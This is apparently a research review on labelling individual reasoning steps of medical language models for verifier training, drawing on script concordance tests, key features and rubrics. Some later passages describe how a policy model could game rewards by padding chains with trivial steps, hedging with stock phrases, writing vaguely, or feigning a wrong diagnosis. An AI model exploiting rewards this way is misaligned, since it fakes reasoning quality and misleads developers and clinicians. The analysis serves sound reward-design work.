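The students agreed most with the residents, but the differences were small. Peyrony and colleagues conclude that less experienced doctors could serve on panels for medical students.

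All the differences in the table between groups of panellists were statistically significant, but that reflects the large number of students. The significance tests don't account for chance in which panellists were drawn, and the team drew each panel only once. The 10-member and 15-member panels of more experienced physicians gave medians 3.5 points apart, almost as large as the 3.7-point gap between the 20-member panels of residents and more experienced physicians. Chance could therefore explain much of the apparent effect of experience.

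Individual students' scores changed more than the averages. When the team replaced the residents with more experienced physicians, most students' scores changed by between -11.5 and +4 points. Replacing emergency physicians with cardiologists, or the reverse, changed the average by less than a point but could change one student's score by eight to ten. The test was not very reliable, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.43 to 0.53. Even so, changing the panel can alter many of the separate marks without changing the average, and a developer would use those marks as step labels.

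Peyrony and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which a panel of teaching doctors gave higher scores than a panel of non-teaching doctors, but the two panels ranked the examinees similarly. So the choice of panel matters less for comparing models on the same test than for getting an absolute score.

### Dividing the time between cases and steps

Generalizability theory, a branch of the statistics of measurement, separates the sources of variation in scores and predicts how reliable a different test design would be. For a test with several items on each case, a simple version is

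reliability = *V*p / (*V*p + *V*c/*n*c + *V*i/(*n*c × *n*i)).

*V*p is the variance in real ability among the people tested. *V*c is the case variance, which arises because the same person does better on some cases than others, relative to everyone else. *V*i is the corresponding variance for items within a case. The test has *n*c cases with *n*i items each. Adding cases reduces the error from both cases and items, whereas adding items to the same cases reduces only the item error.

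New cases take time to read, however, so the formula works like a budget. Take an invented test in which *V*p is 1, *V*c is 6 and *V*i is 12. The examinee has 60 minutes and needs two minutes to read a case and half a minute to answer an item. With one item per case, each case takes 2.5 minutes and 24 cases fit into the hour. The reliability is 1 / (1 + 6/24 + 12/24), or 0.57. Other designs give these results, allowing for fractions of a case:

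| Items per case | Cases | Items in total | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 17.1 | 51 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 67 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 8.6 | 86 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.43 |

The best number of items per case is √(*V*i/*V*c × reading time/time per item). Here that is √(2 × 4), or about 2.8. Using more than one item per case is worthwhile only because each new case takes time to read.

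Fournier and colleagues' recommendation of an average of three questions per case fits this result. They report that one-hour tests with 20 cases and 60 questions reach an alpha above 0.75, and say that a new case for every question is too tiring for examinees. But the figures in the example are invented, so the match is not evidence for their advice.

*How specific is case specificity?* (Norman, Bordage and colleagues, 2006), which Borgohain and Mariathas cite, uses real data from 6,342 medical students on three of the Medical Council of Canada's key-feature examinations, each with about 35 cases. For a fixed examination time, reliability was lowest with one item per case, at 0.541, and highest with two or three, at 0.579. This supports the advice, though the difference of 0.04 is small.

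Norman and colleagues also found that the item variance was more than five times the case variance (0.1106 and 0.0195), so the term "case specificity" is somewhat misleading. With those variances, five items on one case give as much information as about three items on separate cases, compared with only about two under the invented variances. Five labels on the breathless patient may therefore be less redundant than the traditional view of case specificity suggests.

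Labelling every step of a few long chains is still a poor way to compare models. In the invented example, 100 labels on five chains of 20 steps give a reliability of 0.43, while 51 labels on 17 cases give 0.63 in the same time. Labelling more steps of the same five chains could never raise the reliability above 0.45, because it would not reduce the case error. With Norman and colleagues' variances the disadvantage is smaller, but the long chains still have an error variance about 50% higher than three items per case. The true disadvantage is probably greater, because the formula assumes that errors on different items are independent, whereas steps in a chain build on one another.

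Long chains change how best to divide annotators' time, since an annotator who labels step 15 has to read the 14 steps before it. If reading the case and the chain took ten minutes, the best number of labels per chain in the invented example would rise from about three to about six. Key features could help choose which six steps to label.

Adding cases also helps only if the cases differ. Lubarsky and colleagues advise planning the test before writing any questions. A plan for a neurology test would spread the questions over symptoms, diseases, kinds of judgment and settings such as a clinic or an intensive care unit. Testing a model on seventeen patients with suspected embolism would show little about how it reasons about headaches.

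The formula concerns the ranking of those tested, so it applies directly to a developer who wants to know which of several policy models reasons best. If the models are close in ability, *V*p is small and the test needs more cases. The best design for training a verifier may be different. A step that every model gets right doesn't help to rank them, but a verifier can still learn from it as an example of sound reasoning. Fully labelled chains might teach the verifier how an early error affects later steps, whereas more cases would show it more diseases. An experiment could train one verifier on each kind of data, using the same number of annotator hours for both, and test them on new patients.

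### Language models as panellists

Language models might save expert time by writing the questions and supplying the votes. *Using Large Language Models to Generate Script Concordance Test in Medical Education* (Kıyak and Emekli, 2024) tested question writing with models that are now old. In April 2024, ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet each wrote five cases about abdominal pain, with three questions per case. Sixteen radiologists, nine of them residents, answered the questions without knowing where they came from. The spread of their answers was acceptable for 11 of ChatGPT's 15 questions and eight of Claude's. On the others, the panel's answers were, for example, unanimous or scattered over the whole scale. Kıyak and Emekli, who relied on these human votes to find the bad questions, recommend that experts review generated questions before anyone uses them.

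In *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners*, Hudon, Phan and colleagues (2025) went further by also replacing the panel with language models. ChatGPT-4o wrote four cases on heart and lung disease, with eight questions each. ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Microsoft 365 Copilot then answered all 32 questions and explained their answers, once with the course notes in the prompt and once without, making six simulated experts. Twenty-five second-year students took the test, averaging 22.8 out of 32, and Cronbach's alpha was 0.76.

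The answers of the models with course notes had an average correlation of 0.64 with the students' answers, compared with 0.41 for the models without notes. Hudon and colleagues take this as a sign that the notes help a model simulate an expert. But the students had been taught from the same material, so the result may show only that people and models with the same notes give similar answers. Second-year students are also not the standard that a panel is supposed to represent. No human experts answered the questions, so, as Hudon and colleagues acknowledge, the study can't show whether the models judge as clinicians do.

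On a question about how a normal oxygen level affects the hypothesis of pneumonia severe enough to need hospital care, the students earned an average of only 0.15. Without the missing comparison, we can't tell from the data whether nearly all of them misjudged the finding or the key was wrong.

The median credit was 0.75 on 20 of the test's 32 questions. Aggregate scoring can't produce that number from six votes, because one answer would need four votes and another three. The test evidently used some other rule for partial credit, so its alpha is hard to compare with those of ordinary script concordance tests.

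Hudon and colleagues chose six models partly because they believed that six distinct architectures would give enough variety, but the six were only three products, each used twice. Adding notes to a prompt changes the model's input but leaves in place most of what the model learned in training, including its mistakes. If ChatGPT-4o gives too much weight to a raised D-dimer after surgery, both of its votes will probably be wrong unless the notes correct the error. The questions it wrote may also reflect that error.

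A standard formula shows how much shared error costs. If the errors of any two panellists have a correlation of ρ, a panel of *n* is worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* - 1)ρ)

independent panellists. With ρ at 0.5, a guess for illustration, six panellists are worth 1.7 independent ones and 15 are worth 1.9. No panel of any size could be worth more than two. Human panels have shared errors too, but clinicians trained in different places and treating different patients should have fewer of them. With ρ at 0.1, a panel of 15 is worth about six.

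When one model answers the same question 15 times, any variation in its answers comes from random sampling of its output. If it answers +2 twelve times and +1 three times, that doesn't mean that 80% of clinicians would choose +2. Repeated voting also did little to improve GPT-4.1's answers to script concordance questions.

Simulated panels might still be useful for trying out questions before clinicians see them. Before using a simulated panel's answers as a key, a developer would need a human panel to answer a sample of the same questions, then compare the votes. The sample should include questions with a known answer, to measure how often the models make the same mistake.

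### Why experts disagree

A divided vote can mean that the evidence is uncertain, but it can also come from a careless answer, a badly worded question or a gap in someone's knowledge. Suppose that most of a panel choose 0 or +1 for the D-dimer after hip surgery, and one member chooses +2. There are several possible reasons, and different checks reveal them:

| Reason for the +2 | If asked again later | Written reason | After discussion |
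|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked the wrong point | Probably changes | Contradicts the +2 | Changes |
| Thought the blood sample was taken before surgery | Stays, unless the question is reworded | Shows the misreading | Changes |
| Doesn't know that surgery raises D-dimer | Stays | Ignores the surgery | Probably changes |
| Knows this, but still thinks the result is strong evidence | Stays | Takes account of the surgery | May stay |

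Only the last row describes disagreement about what the evidence means. Repeat ratings separate this disagreement from slips and show how much an expert's answers vary for no clear reason. This variation can be large, as with the ten Argentine gastroenterologists, whose second answers agreed only weakly with their first. But repeat ratings can't distinguish a misconception from a considered opinion, because both are equally stable.

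Written reasons can reveal answers that don't match an expert's reasoning. In *Script concordance test issues, the trail of expert calibration*, Perdrix and two colleagues (2026) had 16 experienced physiotherapists answer 21 questions and briefly justify each answer. Of the 336 answers, 37 (11%) appeared inconsistent with the reason given. Twenty of these were doubtful because the reason was too incomplete to judge. The other 17 (5%) showed moderate or strong evidence of inconsistency.

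The team also used a statistical model to find answers that were unexpected given the question and the expert's other answers. It flagged 11, but only three of these were among the 37, and it missed all six of the clearest inconsistencies. An answer can contradict the reason the expert gave for it and still match the rest of the panel, so counting votes won't reveal the contradiction.

The statistics also helped to find invalid answers. Four of the 11 flagged answers came from one physiotherapist, whose reasons seemed to fit the answers. Two researchers independently checked five of this person's answers, including those four, against the theory and practice of physiotherapy and judged all five invalid. The same method would not find a misconception that most of the panel shared, because the statistics would flag the members who were right.

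Panellists can also report unclear items directly. In the French pilot study *On line clinical reasoning assessment with Script Concordance test in urology*, panellists finished the test and then identified any items they found confusing or irrelevant. The test makers removed 18 items because of these reports or the pattern of the panel's votes, and kept 97.

Discussion is the most thorough check, but it takes the most time. Perdrix and colleagues consider it generally impractical for ordinary script concordance tests. Discussion can also sway a minority that was right, so it would help to keep the votes and written reasons from before and after it. A developer could save time by asking for written reasons first and holding discussions only for steps where those reasons did not settle the dispute.

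### Scoring where the experts are divided

Real disagreement remains after all these checks, and it affects how well a set of labels can distinguish good judgment from bad. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a biased coin to explain the problem in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*. Suppose the correct answer to a yes-or-no question is whatever most experts say, and 60% of them say yes. Another expert from the same population will be right 60% of the time, and someone tossing a fair coin will be right 50% of the time. On 100 such questions, the expert has almost no chance of scoring 80. If 90% of experts agree, the expert's expected score rises to 90%, while the coin's stays at 50%.

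They tested this on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists had supplied the key, and three others served as the human comparison. These are the accuracies for detecting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers:

| Radiologists who agreed on the key | X-rays | Other radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |

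The models trailed the radiologists by 26 points on cases where the key was unanimous, but by only five to seven points where it was most divided. A test with mostly divided cases would have made the models look nearly as good as the radiologists. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement whenever the experts' own scores are not high.

This seems to contradict script concordance testing, whose designers look for questions that divide the panel. In *Assessment of clinical reasoning in the context of uncertainty*, Charlin, Gagnon and colleagues (2006) sorted questions by how much the panel varied, to see which kind separates examinees best. The number of possible answers explains most of the apparent contradiction. On the invented D-dimer item from earlier, eight panellists chose 0, six chose +1 and one chose +2. A clinician who answers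 as the panel does scores 0.84 on average, and someone who picks one of the five answers at random scores 0.38. If 15 panellists split eight to seven on a yes-or-no question, both would average 0.94.

A divided vote on a five-point scale can still be informative if the answers cluster. But if clinicians split almost evenly over whether a reasoning step is "correct" or "incorrect", the label can't be used to tell a competent verifier from one that guesses at random.

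Elangovan and colleagues are partly right that asking for the distribution of experts' answers, instead of a single answer, doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a verifier gives a probability that an expert will say yes, and its penalty is the squared difference between that probability and the expert's answer (1 for yes, 0 for no). When 60% of experts say yes, an informed verifier that gives 60% has an average penalty of 0.24. An uninformed one that gives 50% has 0.25, which is hardly worse, but one that gives 100% has 0.40. Scoring against the distribution can therefore expose overconfidence, the fault in step 3, on a divided question even where it barely rewards knowledge.

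Sorting labels by agreement takes several raters per step, because a single rater gives no information about agreement, and even a handful gives only a rough sorting. If 60% of experts would say yes, five random experts will still be unanimous about 9% of the time. In Elangovan and colleagues' account, a further physician who settles a dispute, as in ER-Reason, adds one more opinion but doesn't make the answer certain. A developer who can afford only one label for most steps would need several clinicians to label a random sample of those steps to estimate how many of the rest are in dispute.

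## Turning the three instruments into labels for training a verifier

Developers have begun to train medical language models with labels on individual reasoning steps. A judging model usually assigns these labels using a list of criteria. Some of these systems resemble one of the three instruments from medical education, but the ones described here don't include disagreement among clinicians in their labels.

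### Step labels in recent medical systems

*FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models that search the medical literature before they answer a question. Its criteria follow the stages of evidence-based medicine: ask a clear question, acquire evidence, appraise it, apply it to the patient and assess the decision. For each step, a judging model marks the criteria for that type of step as met or unmet. It checks whether a search query targets a real gap in what the trained model knows, and whether the trained model has reviewed its own conclusion when it gives a final answer.

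The team and its clinicians started with 26 criteria. An automatic procedure cut these to 15, partly by removing any criterion met by more than 95% or fewer than 5% of sample chains, since such criteria do little to distinguish between chains. But this rule would also remove a safety check that models almost never include, even though that check is especially important to teach a verifier.

The team trained two sizes of the Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. These are their average accuracies on seven sets of medical questions:

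| Reward during training | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Final answers, plus marks spread over the whole chain | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Final answers, plus marks on each step | 47.8% | 61.2% |

Assigning marks to the steps that earned them added 6.8 and 4.7 points, while assigning them to the whole chain barely helped. (The paper's introduction reports a gain of 10.8 points over answer-only training, but its results support the 5.8 in the abstract.) The advantage shrank to 1.1 and 2.1 points for models that had first been trained on another model's worked examples.

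FaithMed is closest to a rubric such as R-IDEA, because many of its criteria test for a pattern in the text. One is met when the model names a tempting diagnosis, finds evidence against it and changes its diagnosis. A model that goes straight to the right diagnosis does not meet that criterion, but could do so by pretending to favour a wrong one first. No criterion covers how much a finding should change belief in a diagnosis. The criteria are also the same for every patient, so none can specify the kidney check.

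*MIND* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to interview simulated psychiatric patients for up to ten turns and then choose one of four categories: depression, anxiety, mixed or other. At each turn, a judging model gives the reasoning three scores from 0 to 2, for how well it organises the symptoms, whether it weighs competing diagnoses, and whether it justifies the next question or the diagnosis. The system also keeps a running record of the evidence, the diagnoses still under consideration and the checks still to be done. In the invented hip-surgery case, a record like this would have made heart failure harder to lose track of.

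The larger MIND model chose the right category 69.0% of the time with one patient simulator, compared with 60.2% for the best competing system. Without the reward for reasoning, its accuracy fell to 65.3%. The team removed all three scores together, so the result doesn't show how much the score for weighing rival diagnoses contributed.

That score resembles a rubric for differential diagnosis, and the list of outstanding checks resembles a set of key features. MIND has no scoring key from clinicians, and its 0-to-2 scores come from a single judging model. In a sample of 100 turns, two medically trained annotators found 77.4% of the fields in the running record fully correct, but they did not check the scores.

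MedPRMBench comes closest to covering all three instruments. Its 14 kinds of planted error include overconfident claims, which a script concordance item could test, omitted safety checks and prerequisites, which are natural key features, and narrowed differentials and dismissed alternatives, which a rubric would mark. The verifier that Zheng and colleagues trained on these errors found 75.7% of the wrong steps in the corrupted chains and accepted 95.2% of the sound ones. It caught 96.8% of the steps that dismissed alternatives, but only 68.8% of omitted safety checks and 53.4% of omitted prerequisites. Training on examples with omitted safety checks raised the share of these errors it caught by 20 points compared with training on a matched set without them, so more labelled omissions would probably help.

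The labels are still binary, so a slightly overconfident step and a wildly overconfident one get the same label. The team also discarded some of the disagreement by adopting a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and by dropping 1,600 of almost 15,000 candidate questions whose corrections failed that vote. A graded label might be most useful for some of those dropped questions. The public release keeps the physicians' original annotations, so other researchers could check this.

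Physicians' review improved the verifier. Without it, the share of errors the verifier found was 6.6 percentage points lower, and its false alarm rate on sound chains was 5.6% instead of 2.1%.

A search of machine-learning preprints found no verifier trained on the votes of a script concordance panel. The search did not cover key-feature scoring keys, so a verifier trained on those may exist. ER-Reason (Mehandru et al.) comes closest to having suitable data, but it uses its ratings to evaluate models rather than train them.

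Miao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *C-MIG*, reward changes in belief without asking any experts. Their policy model searches for documents and summarises what it finds. A second model, which stays fixed during training, estimates how probable the known diagnosis is with and without the summary:

gain = log P(diagnosis | case and summary) - log P(diagnosis | case).

The policy model earns a reward if the gain is positive and at least as large as the median positive gain in its batch. This rewards useful evidence even when its wording doesn't match the answer key. But because a larger gain never earns less, a summary that exaggerated the D-dimer would probably earn at least as much as a careful one if the patient did have an embolism.

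### A label for each type of step

The design in the rest of this section is a proposal that combines the three instruments, and it has not been tested. An annotator would first sort each step by type:

- A belief update says how a finding changes the likelihood of a diagnosis. Its label is a panel's distribution of votes from -2 to +2.
- A critical decision is one on which the case turns. Its label says whether the model met the key feature.
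- A comparison lists, ranks or chooses between diagnoses. It gets 2 if the evidence supports it and no serious contender is missing, 1 if the leading diagnosis is defensible but the model ignores a rival or sounds too certain, and 0 if the evidence points elsewhere.
- A plain statement of fact, such as "the D-dimer is raised", keeps an ordinary right-or-wrong label, because the patient's notes can settle it.

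The label lists each omission and each harmful action by name, in separate fields. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that medical verifiers typically return a score with little or no justification. When an omission is named, developers can see what to fix and clinicians can see what to check.

These are the labels for the invented case. The votes for step 2 are as invented as those for step 3.

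| Step | Type | Label | Omission | Harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Embolism, pneumonia or heart failure | Comparison | 2 out of 2; key feature "consider embolism" met | None | None |
| 2. Clear X-ray makes pneumonia less likely | Belief update | Four votes for -2, nine for -1, two for 0; the model's answer is -1 | None | None |
| 3. Raised D-dimer makes embolism much more likely | Belief update | Eight votes for 0, six for +1, one for +2; the model's answer is +2 | None | None |
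| 4. Order a CT angiogram | Critical decision | Key feature "order a scan that can show a clot" met | Kidney check | None known |
| 5. The diagnosis is pulmonary embolism | Comparison | 1 out of 2 | No reason for or against heart failure | None |

Step 5 loses a point because the model settles on embolism before the scan result arrives and never deals with heart failure. Step 4 has an omission but no harmful action, because the notes contain no evidence that the patient's kidneys are weak. If they did, ordering the contrast dye without a good reason would belong in the last column.

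For a belief update, the verifier would predict the panel's votes from the case, the earlier steps, the diagnosis and the new finding, without seeing the model's own opinion of how strong the finding is. A separate calculation would then use the predicted votes to work out the credit for the model's answer. Withholding the model's opinion and calculating credit separately keeps confident wording from influencing the verifier's prediction, and lets the same prediction score both "slightly more likely" and "much more likely".

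### Training on a divided vote

The usual training loss for a prediction of this kind is cross-entropy. If *p*(*k*) is the share of the panel that chose *k*, and *q*(*k*) is the probability that the verifier gives it, the loss is

L = -Σ *p*(*k*) log *q*(*k*),

summed over the five points of the scale. For step 3 this becomes

L = -(8/15) log *q*(0) - (6/15) log *q*(+1) - (1/15) log *q*(+2).

The loss is lowest when the verifier's probabilities equal the panel's shares. The table compares this with ordinary training, in which the label is only the most popular answer, 0, and the loss is -log *q*(0):

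| Verifier's prediction for step 3 | Loss with the panel's votes | Loss with only the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| The panel's own shares | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 20% on every point | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| 90% on 0, 2.5% on each other point | 1.78 | 0.11 |

A verifier trained only on the panel's most popular answer learns to be certain of that answer, even though almost half the panel rejected it. Training on the panel's votes instead penalises that certainty more than assigning equal probability to every answer.

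This loss equals the average of the ordinary losses for 15 separate labels, one from each panellist. A developer who can't afford full panels for every step could therefore collect one vote per step, each from a randomly chosen clinician, over many similar steps. The verifier would learn roughly the same distribution, with more noise. The developer could then keep the full panels for the smaller set of steps used for checking.

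Cross-entropy has two drawbacks here. It ignores the order of the five points, so it penalizes misplaced probability equally on -2 and +1 if nobody chose either. The ranked probability score, the rule for ordered answers described earlier, would fix that. Cross-entropy also teaches the verifier that an answer never occurs if nobody on the panel chose it, but a point that 10% of clinicians would choose gets no votes in about a fifth of random panels of 15. Adding a fraction of a vote to every point before computing the shares would prevent this.

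### Why the policy model still moves to the favourite

The same votes have a different effect when a developer uses them to reward a policy model. Suppose the policy model writes "no change" with probability π(0), "more likely" with probability π(+1) and "much more likely" with probability π(+2). Its expected credit for step 3 is

π(0) × 1 + π(+1) × 0.75 + π(+2) × 0.125.

Moving probability from any other answer to the answer 0 ("no change") raises this sum, so the best policy is to write "no change" every time. A policy model that copied the panel's spread would average 0.84, while one that always gave the panel's most common answer would get 1. Using the panel's shares instead of the credits leaves the best policy the same, because "no change" still has the largest share, 8/15. The verifier behaves differently because of the logarithm in its loss. If anyone on the panel chose an answer,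 the penalty grows without limit as the verifier's probability for that answer approaches zero, whereas expected credit has no such penalty.

Many training methods also penalise a policy model for drifting too far from its starting point, as Zhang and colleagues do in FaithMed. This preserves some variety, but that variety depends on the starting model and the size of the penalty, and has no particular connection with the panel's views.

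One remedy is to have the policy model output a probability distribution over the answers and grade it with a proper scoring rule. A simpler one is to give full credit to every answer chosen by at least a set share of the panel, and none to the rest. If the threshold is a fifth of the panel, 0 and +1 both earn full credit on step 3, so training doesn't push the policy model away from either.

The threshold has to be chosen carefully, though. On the three invented questions used earlier to show the reward for middle answers, answering 0 every time earns full marks if the threshold is a fifth. Raising the threshold to a third means that answering 0 earns marks on only one of the three questions, and it still accepts both answers on step 3. But an answer near the threshold can then gain or lose all its marks because one panellist changed their mind.

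### From step scores to a score for the chain

In mathematics, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, which makes sense when each score is the probability that a step is correct and the solution needs every step to be correct. A credit of 0.75 means that an answer was three-quarters as popular as the most popular answer, not that it has a 25% chance of being wrong. Multiplying these credits would give a solution with five acceptable steps at 0.75 a score of 0.24, and one with ten such steps a score of 0.06.

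The alternative proposed here is a weighted mean with a veto:

chain score = Σ *w*ₜ*s*ₜ / Σ *w*ₜ, or 0 if any step contains a harmful action,

where *s*ₜ is the score for step *t* and *w*ₜ is its weight. With equal weights, the methods compare like this:

| Chain of five steps | Product | Lowest step | Mean | Mean with veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All acceptable, at 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
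| Four at 1, one poor but harmless step at 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Four at 1, one harmful step at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| The invented case | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

(The invented case scores 1, 1, 0.125, 0.5 and 0.5. Rubric marks count as a fraction of 2, and step 4 averages the scan, which earns 1, with the missing kidney check, which earns 0.)

The product ranks a chain of five acceptable steps slightly below a chain with a poor step, but the plain mean ranks it below a chain that could injure the patient, so the mean has to be used with the veto.

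Taking the lowest step score avoids both mistakes, and Zheng and colleagues used it for MedPRMBench. But an answer with one weak step can then score the same as an answer with five. When they used the lowest score to pick the best of 64 answers to each question, the pick was less accurate than a simple majority vote in five of six comparisons. Weighting the votes by these scores was more accurate than the simple vote in all six, by 0.2 to 1.1 points, though only one gain was statistically significant. The verifier's errors may explain the poor picks just as well as the use of the lowest score does.

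Equal weights are a reasonable start, as they are for key features. MedPRMBench's severity grades would be little help in setting unequal weights, because a rule assigns the grades and 97% of the corrupted test chains fall in the top two of the four.

A model can raise its mean score by padding its reasoning. If the model in the invented case added ten trivial but correct belief updates, its mean would rise from 0.63 to 0.88. Averaging within each type of step and then across types would reduce this effect, with the score rising only from 0.60 to 0.73. A developer could also penalise very long chains. In *Breaking Failure Cascades*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) train models to answer questions about medical images and deduct reward for chains with fewer than four or more than ten steps.

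If the veto depends on a trained verifier, it will miss some dangers. MedPRMBench's verifier missed about three in ten of the steps that omitted a safety check. Fixed rules are more dependable where they exist, such as a rule against prescribing a drug to a patient with a recorded allergy to it. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) describes a clinical verifier in which a fixed safety rule blocks a proposal outright. However, the training run it reports added the rewards together and left out a separate veto for correctness.

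A veto can also slow learning, because a policy model that breaks the rule on every attempt scores 0 every time and gets no signal about which attempts were better. The veto doesn't penalize a model that avoids harm by recommending nothing, so the score must still include the key features for an adequate plan.

### Steps that depend on earlier steps

An ordinary script concordance item doesn't depend on other items, but step 4 of the invented chain follows from step 3. Jung and colleagues found strong links between steps in reasoning about medical images. The earlier the first invalid step came, the more often the final answer was wrong. Among chains with wrong answers, those with an earlier first invalid step also had a larger share of invalid steps afterward. Early errors may cause later ones, though hard questions could also produce both.

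They responded by penalising early errors most. When the final answer is wrong, the penalty for an invalid step *k* in a chain of *K* steps grows by a factor of

exp(1 - (*k* - 1)/(*K* - 1)).

In a five-step chain, the factors are 2.7, 2.1, 1.6, 1.3 and 1. The share of early failures fell from 58.6% to 13.4% after training. The training reward and the team's measure of failures used the same criteria for a valid step, so part of the fall may come from the model learning what the judge accepts.

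This method would do little for the invented chain. The chain's diagnosis is right, and the extra penalties apply only when the final answer is wrong. The judge also counts a step as valid if it contributes to the correct answer, even when it departs from the reference reasoning, so the step that overstates the D-dimer would probably pass.

For graded labels, the panel would need to judge each new step in light of the model's earlier steps. At step 4, it would judge whether a CT angiogram is sensible for someone who now thinks embolism much more likely. The panel would then give credit for a reasonable plan even if it followed an overstatement, and would mark down the overstatement only once, at step 3.

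Panellists should accept the model's earlier judgments for this purpose, but not facts that it made up. In the MedPRMBench chain with the invented blood result, later steps that rely on that result may follow logically and still be useless to the patient. The labels for those steps should link back to the original error, as in the rule that Jiang and colleagues propose for whole answers.

Judging steps in context takes a lot of work, because no two chains are the same. Some votes on belief updates can be reused. If the question is only how strongly a raised D-dimer supports embolism five days after hip surgery, the same votes can apply to every chain about this patient that has the same findings in view. Votes on decisions can be reused less often, because whether to scan depends on the probability the model assigns to embolism at that step.

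### Ordinary prose and the -2 to +2 scale

Models rarely use the scale's wording. "Much more likely" is clearly +2, but "raises concern for", "is consistent with" and "supports" have no fixed score. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that script concordance tests have not traditionally served as a general rubric for open-ended text.

A step's score can depend as much on where a reader places its wording on the scale as on the medicine. If step 3 had said that the D-dimer "points to" embolism, it would score 0.75 if the reader took that as +1 and 0.125 if the reader took it as +2. Before using such scores, a developer could have two clinicians place a sample of phrases independently and calculate a weighted kappa. Some sentences also need splitting. For example, "The clear X-ray makes pneumonia less likely and embolism more likely"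 contains two updates, and the panel may agree with only one of them.

The developer could instead have the policy model end each belief update with a number from the scale. This removes the guesswork, but the number may not match the sentence before it. A spot check by readers who can't see the numbers would show how often the two conflict.

If the developer scores an unclear phrase as the average of its possible readings, a policy model can also avoid the lowest scores by writing vaguely. Scoring the phrase by its worst plausible reading would remove that advantage. The model could still express uncertainty precisely, for example by writing "slightly more likely".

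Criteria that reward caution need the same scrutiny. One of FaithMed's criteria rewards an explicit hedge when the evidence is weak but does not penalize hedging when the evidence is strong, so a policy model could satisfy it by putting a stock phrase in every answer.

Lee, Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning*, have already trained a model with a graded reward on an ordered scale, though for final answers. The model judges how well published evidence links a gene to a disease, in five classes from "no known disease relationship" to "definitive". The reward is

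4 × (1 - distance from the experts' class / 2),

which runs from 4 for an exact match to -4 for the opposite end of the scale. The middle class is never more than two places away, so it never earns less than 0. If the five classes were equally common, always choosing the middle would earn 1.6 on average, and always choosing one end would earn 0.

The trained model picked the exact class 73% of the time, so it probably did not hedge by choosing middle classes, although a constant answer can also score well on a test set dominated by one class. A graded reward need not produce hedging if the model can learn the right answers. Hedging is harder to avoid when panels are divided, because even a sound reading of the case does not guarantee full credit.

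### A test of graded labels against binary ones

The most direct test would label the same chains in both forms and train a verifier on each set of labels. The chains should come from a policy model working unaided, so that the errors are its own and not planted. Two hundred cases, with about eight steps per chain, would give about 1,600 steps. Five clinicians would mark every step as acceptable or unacceptable, and five others from similar backgrounds would give each step the graded label for its type. Separate groups are better because a clinician who has just rejected a step will tend to grade it to match. At a minute per judgment, the labelling would take about 270 hours, plus the time to read the cases.

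That many steps is too few to train a verifier from scratch. Every version could start from the same verifier, already trained on a larger set such as MedPRMBench, and continue with one of three kinds of label:

| Version | Label for a step |
|---|---|
| Binary | The majority verdict, acceptable or unacceptable |
| Binary with shares | The share of the five clinicians who accepted the step |
| Graded | Panel votes, key-feature marks and rubric marks, by type of step |

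The middle version matters because graded labels differ from binary ones both in recording disagreement and in using a different scale for each type of step. If binary labels with shares worked as well as graded labels, recording disagreement would be enough and the rest of the design would be unnecessary.

The test cases should come from specialties absent from the training cases. Lee and colleagues did something similar by assigning whole expert panels to either training or testing, so that they tested their model on experts and fields not in its training data. A new panel of 15 would then judge the steps in the test cases.

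A binary verifier gives the probability that a step is acceptable, while a graded one predicts a spread of votes, so comparing them requires a common task. The experimenter could show each verifier two versions of a step that differ only in strength, such as "more likely" and "much more likely", and measure how often it rates the fresh panel's preferred version higher. A verifier trained on binary labels may well accept both. The experimenter should report results separately for each level of panel agreement, as Elangovan and colleagues recommend.

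Calibration is easier to compare. Across all answers that the graded verifier gives a probability of about 40%, about 40% of the fresh panel's votes should agree. The same check for the binary versions would use the share of new clinicians who accept a step.

An experimenter could test whether the verifier rewards constant answers by rewriting the test chains so that every belief update is "no change", then so that every one is "slightly more likely", and so on through the scale. Another set would keep the direction of each update but soften every strong claim. The rewritten chains should score clearly lower than careful ones. If any constant answer scores about as well as real reasoning, the verifier isn't safe to use as a reward, however accurate it is on ordinary chains.

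Small differences between versions of the verifier would mean little. When Zheng and colleagues trained the MedPRMBench verifier with three random seeds, the share of errors it found had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Each version would therefore need several training runs. The experimenter should also report missed omissions and false alarms separately, because a verifier can miss fewer omissions just by flagging more steps.

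If the graded verifier passed these checks, the last stage would be to train a policy model with each version and have clinicians compare the resulting chains without knowing which model wrote them. Comparing only the final diagnoses could miss a difference. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, adding a reward for consulting the right kinds of evidence raised accuracy only from 73% to 75%, but it raised the overlap with the experts' choice of evidence from 0.39 to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the graded labels, the clinicians would need to count overstated findings, missing checks, harmful orders, and times when a model softened a finding that should have settled the case.
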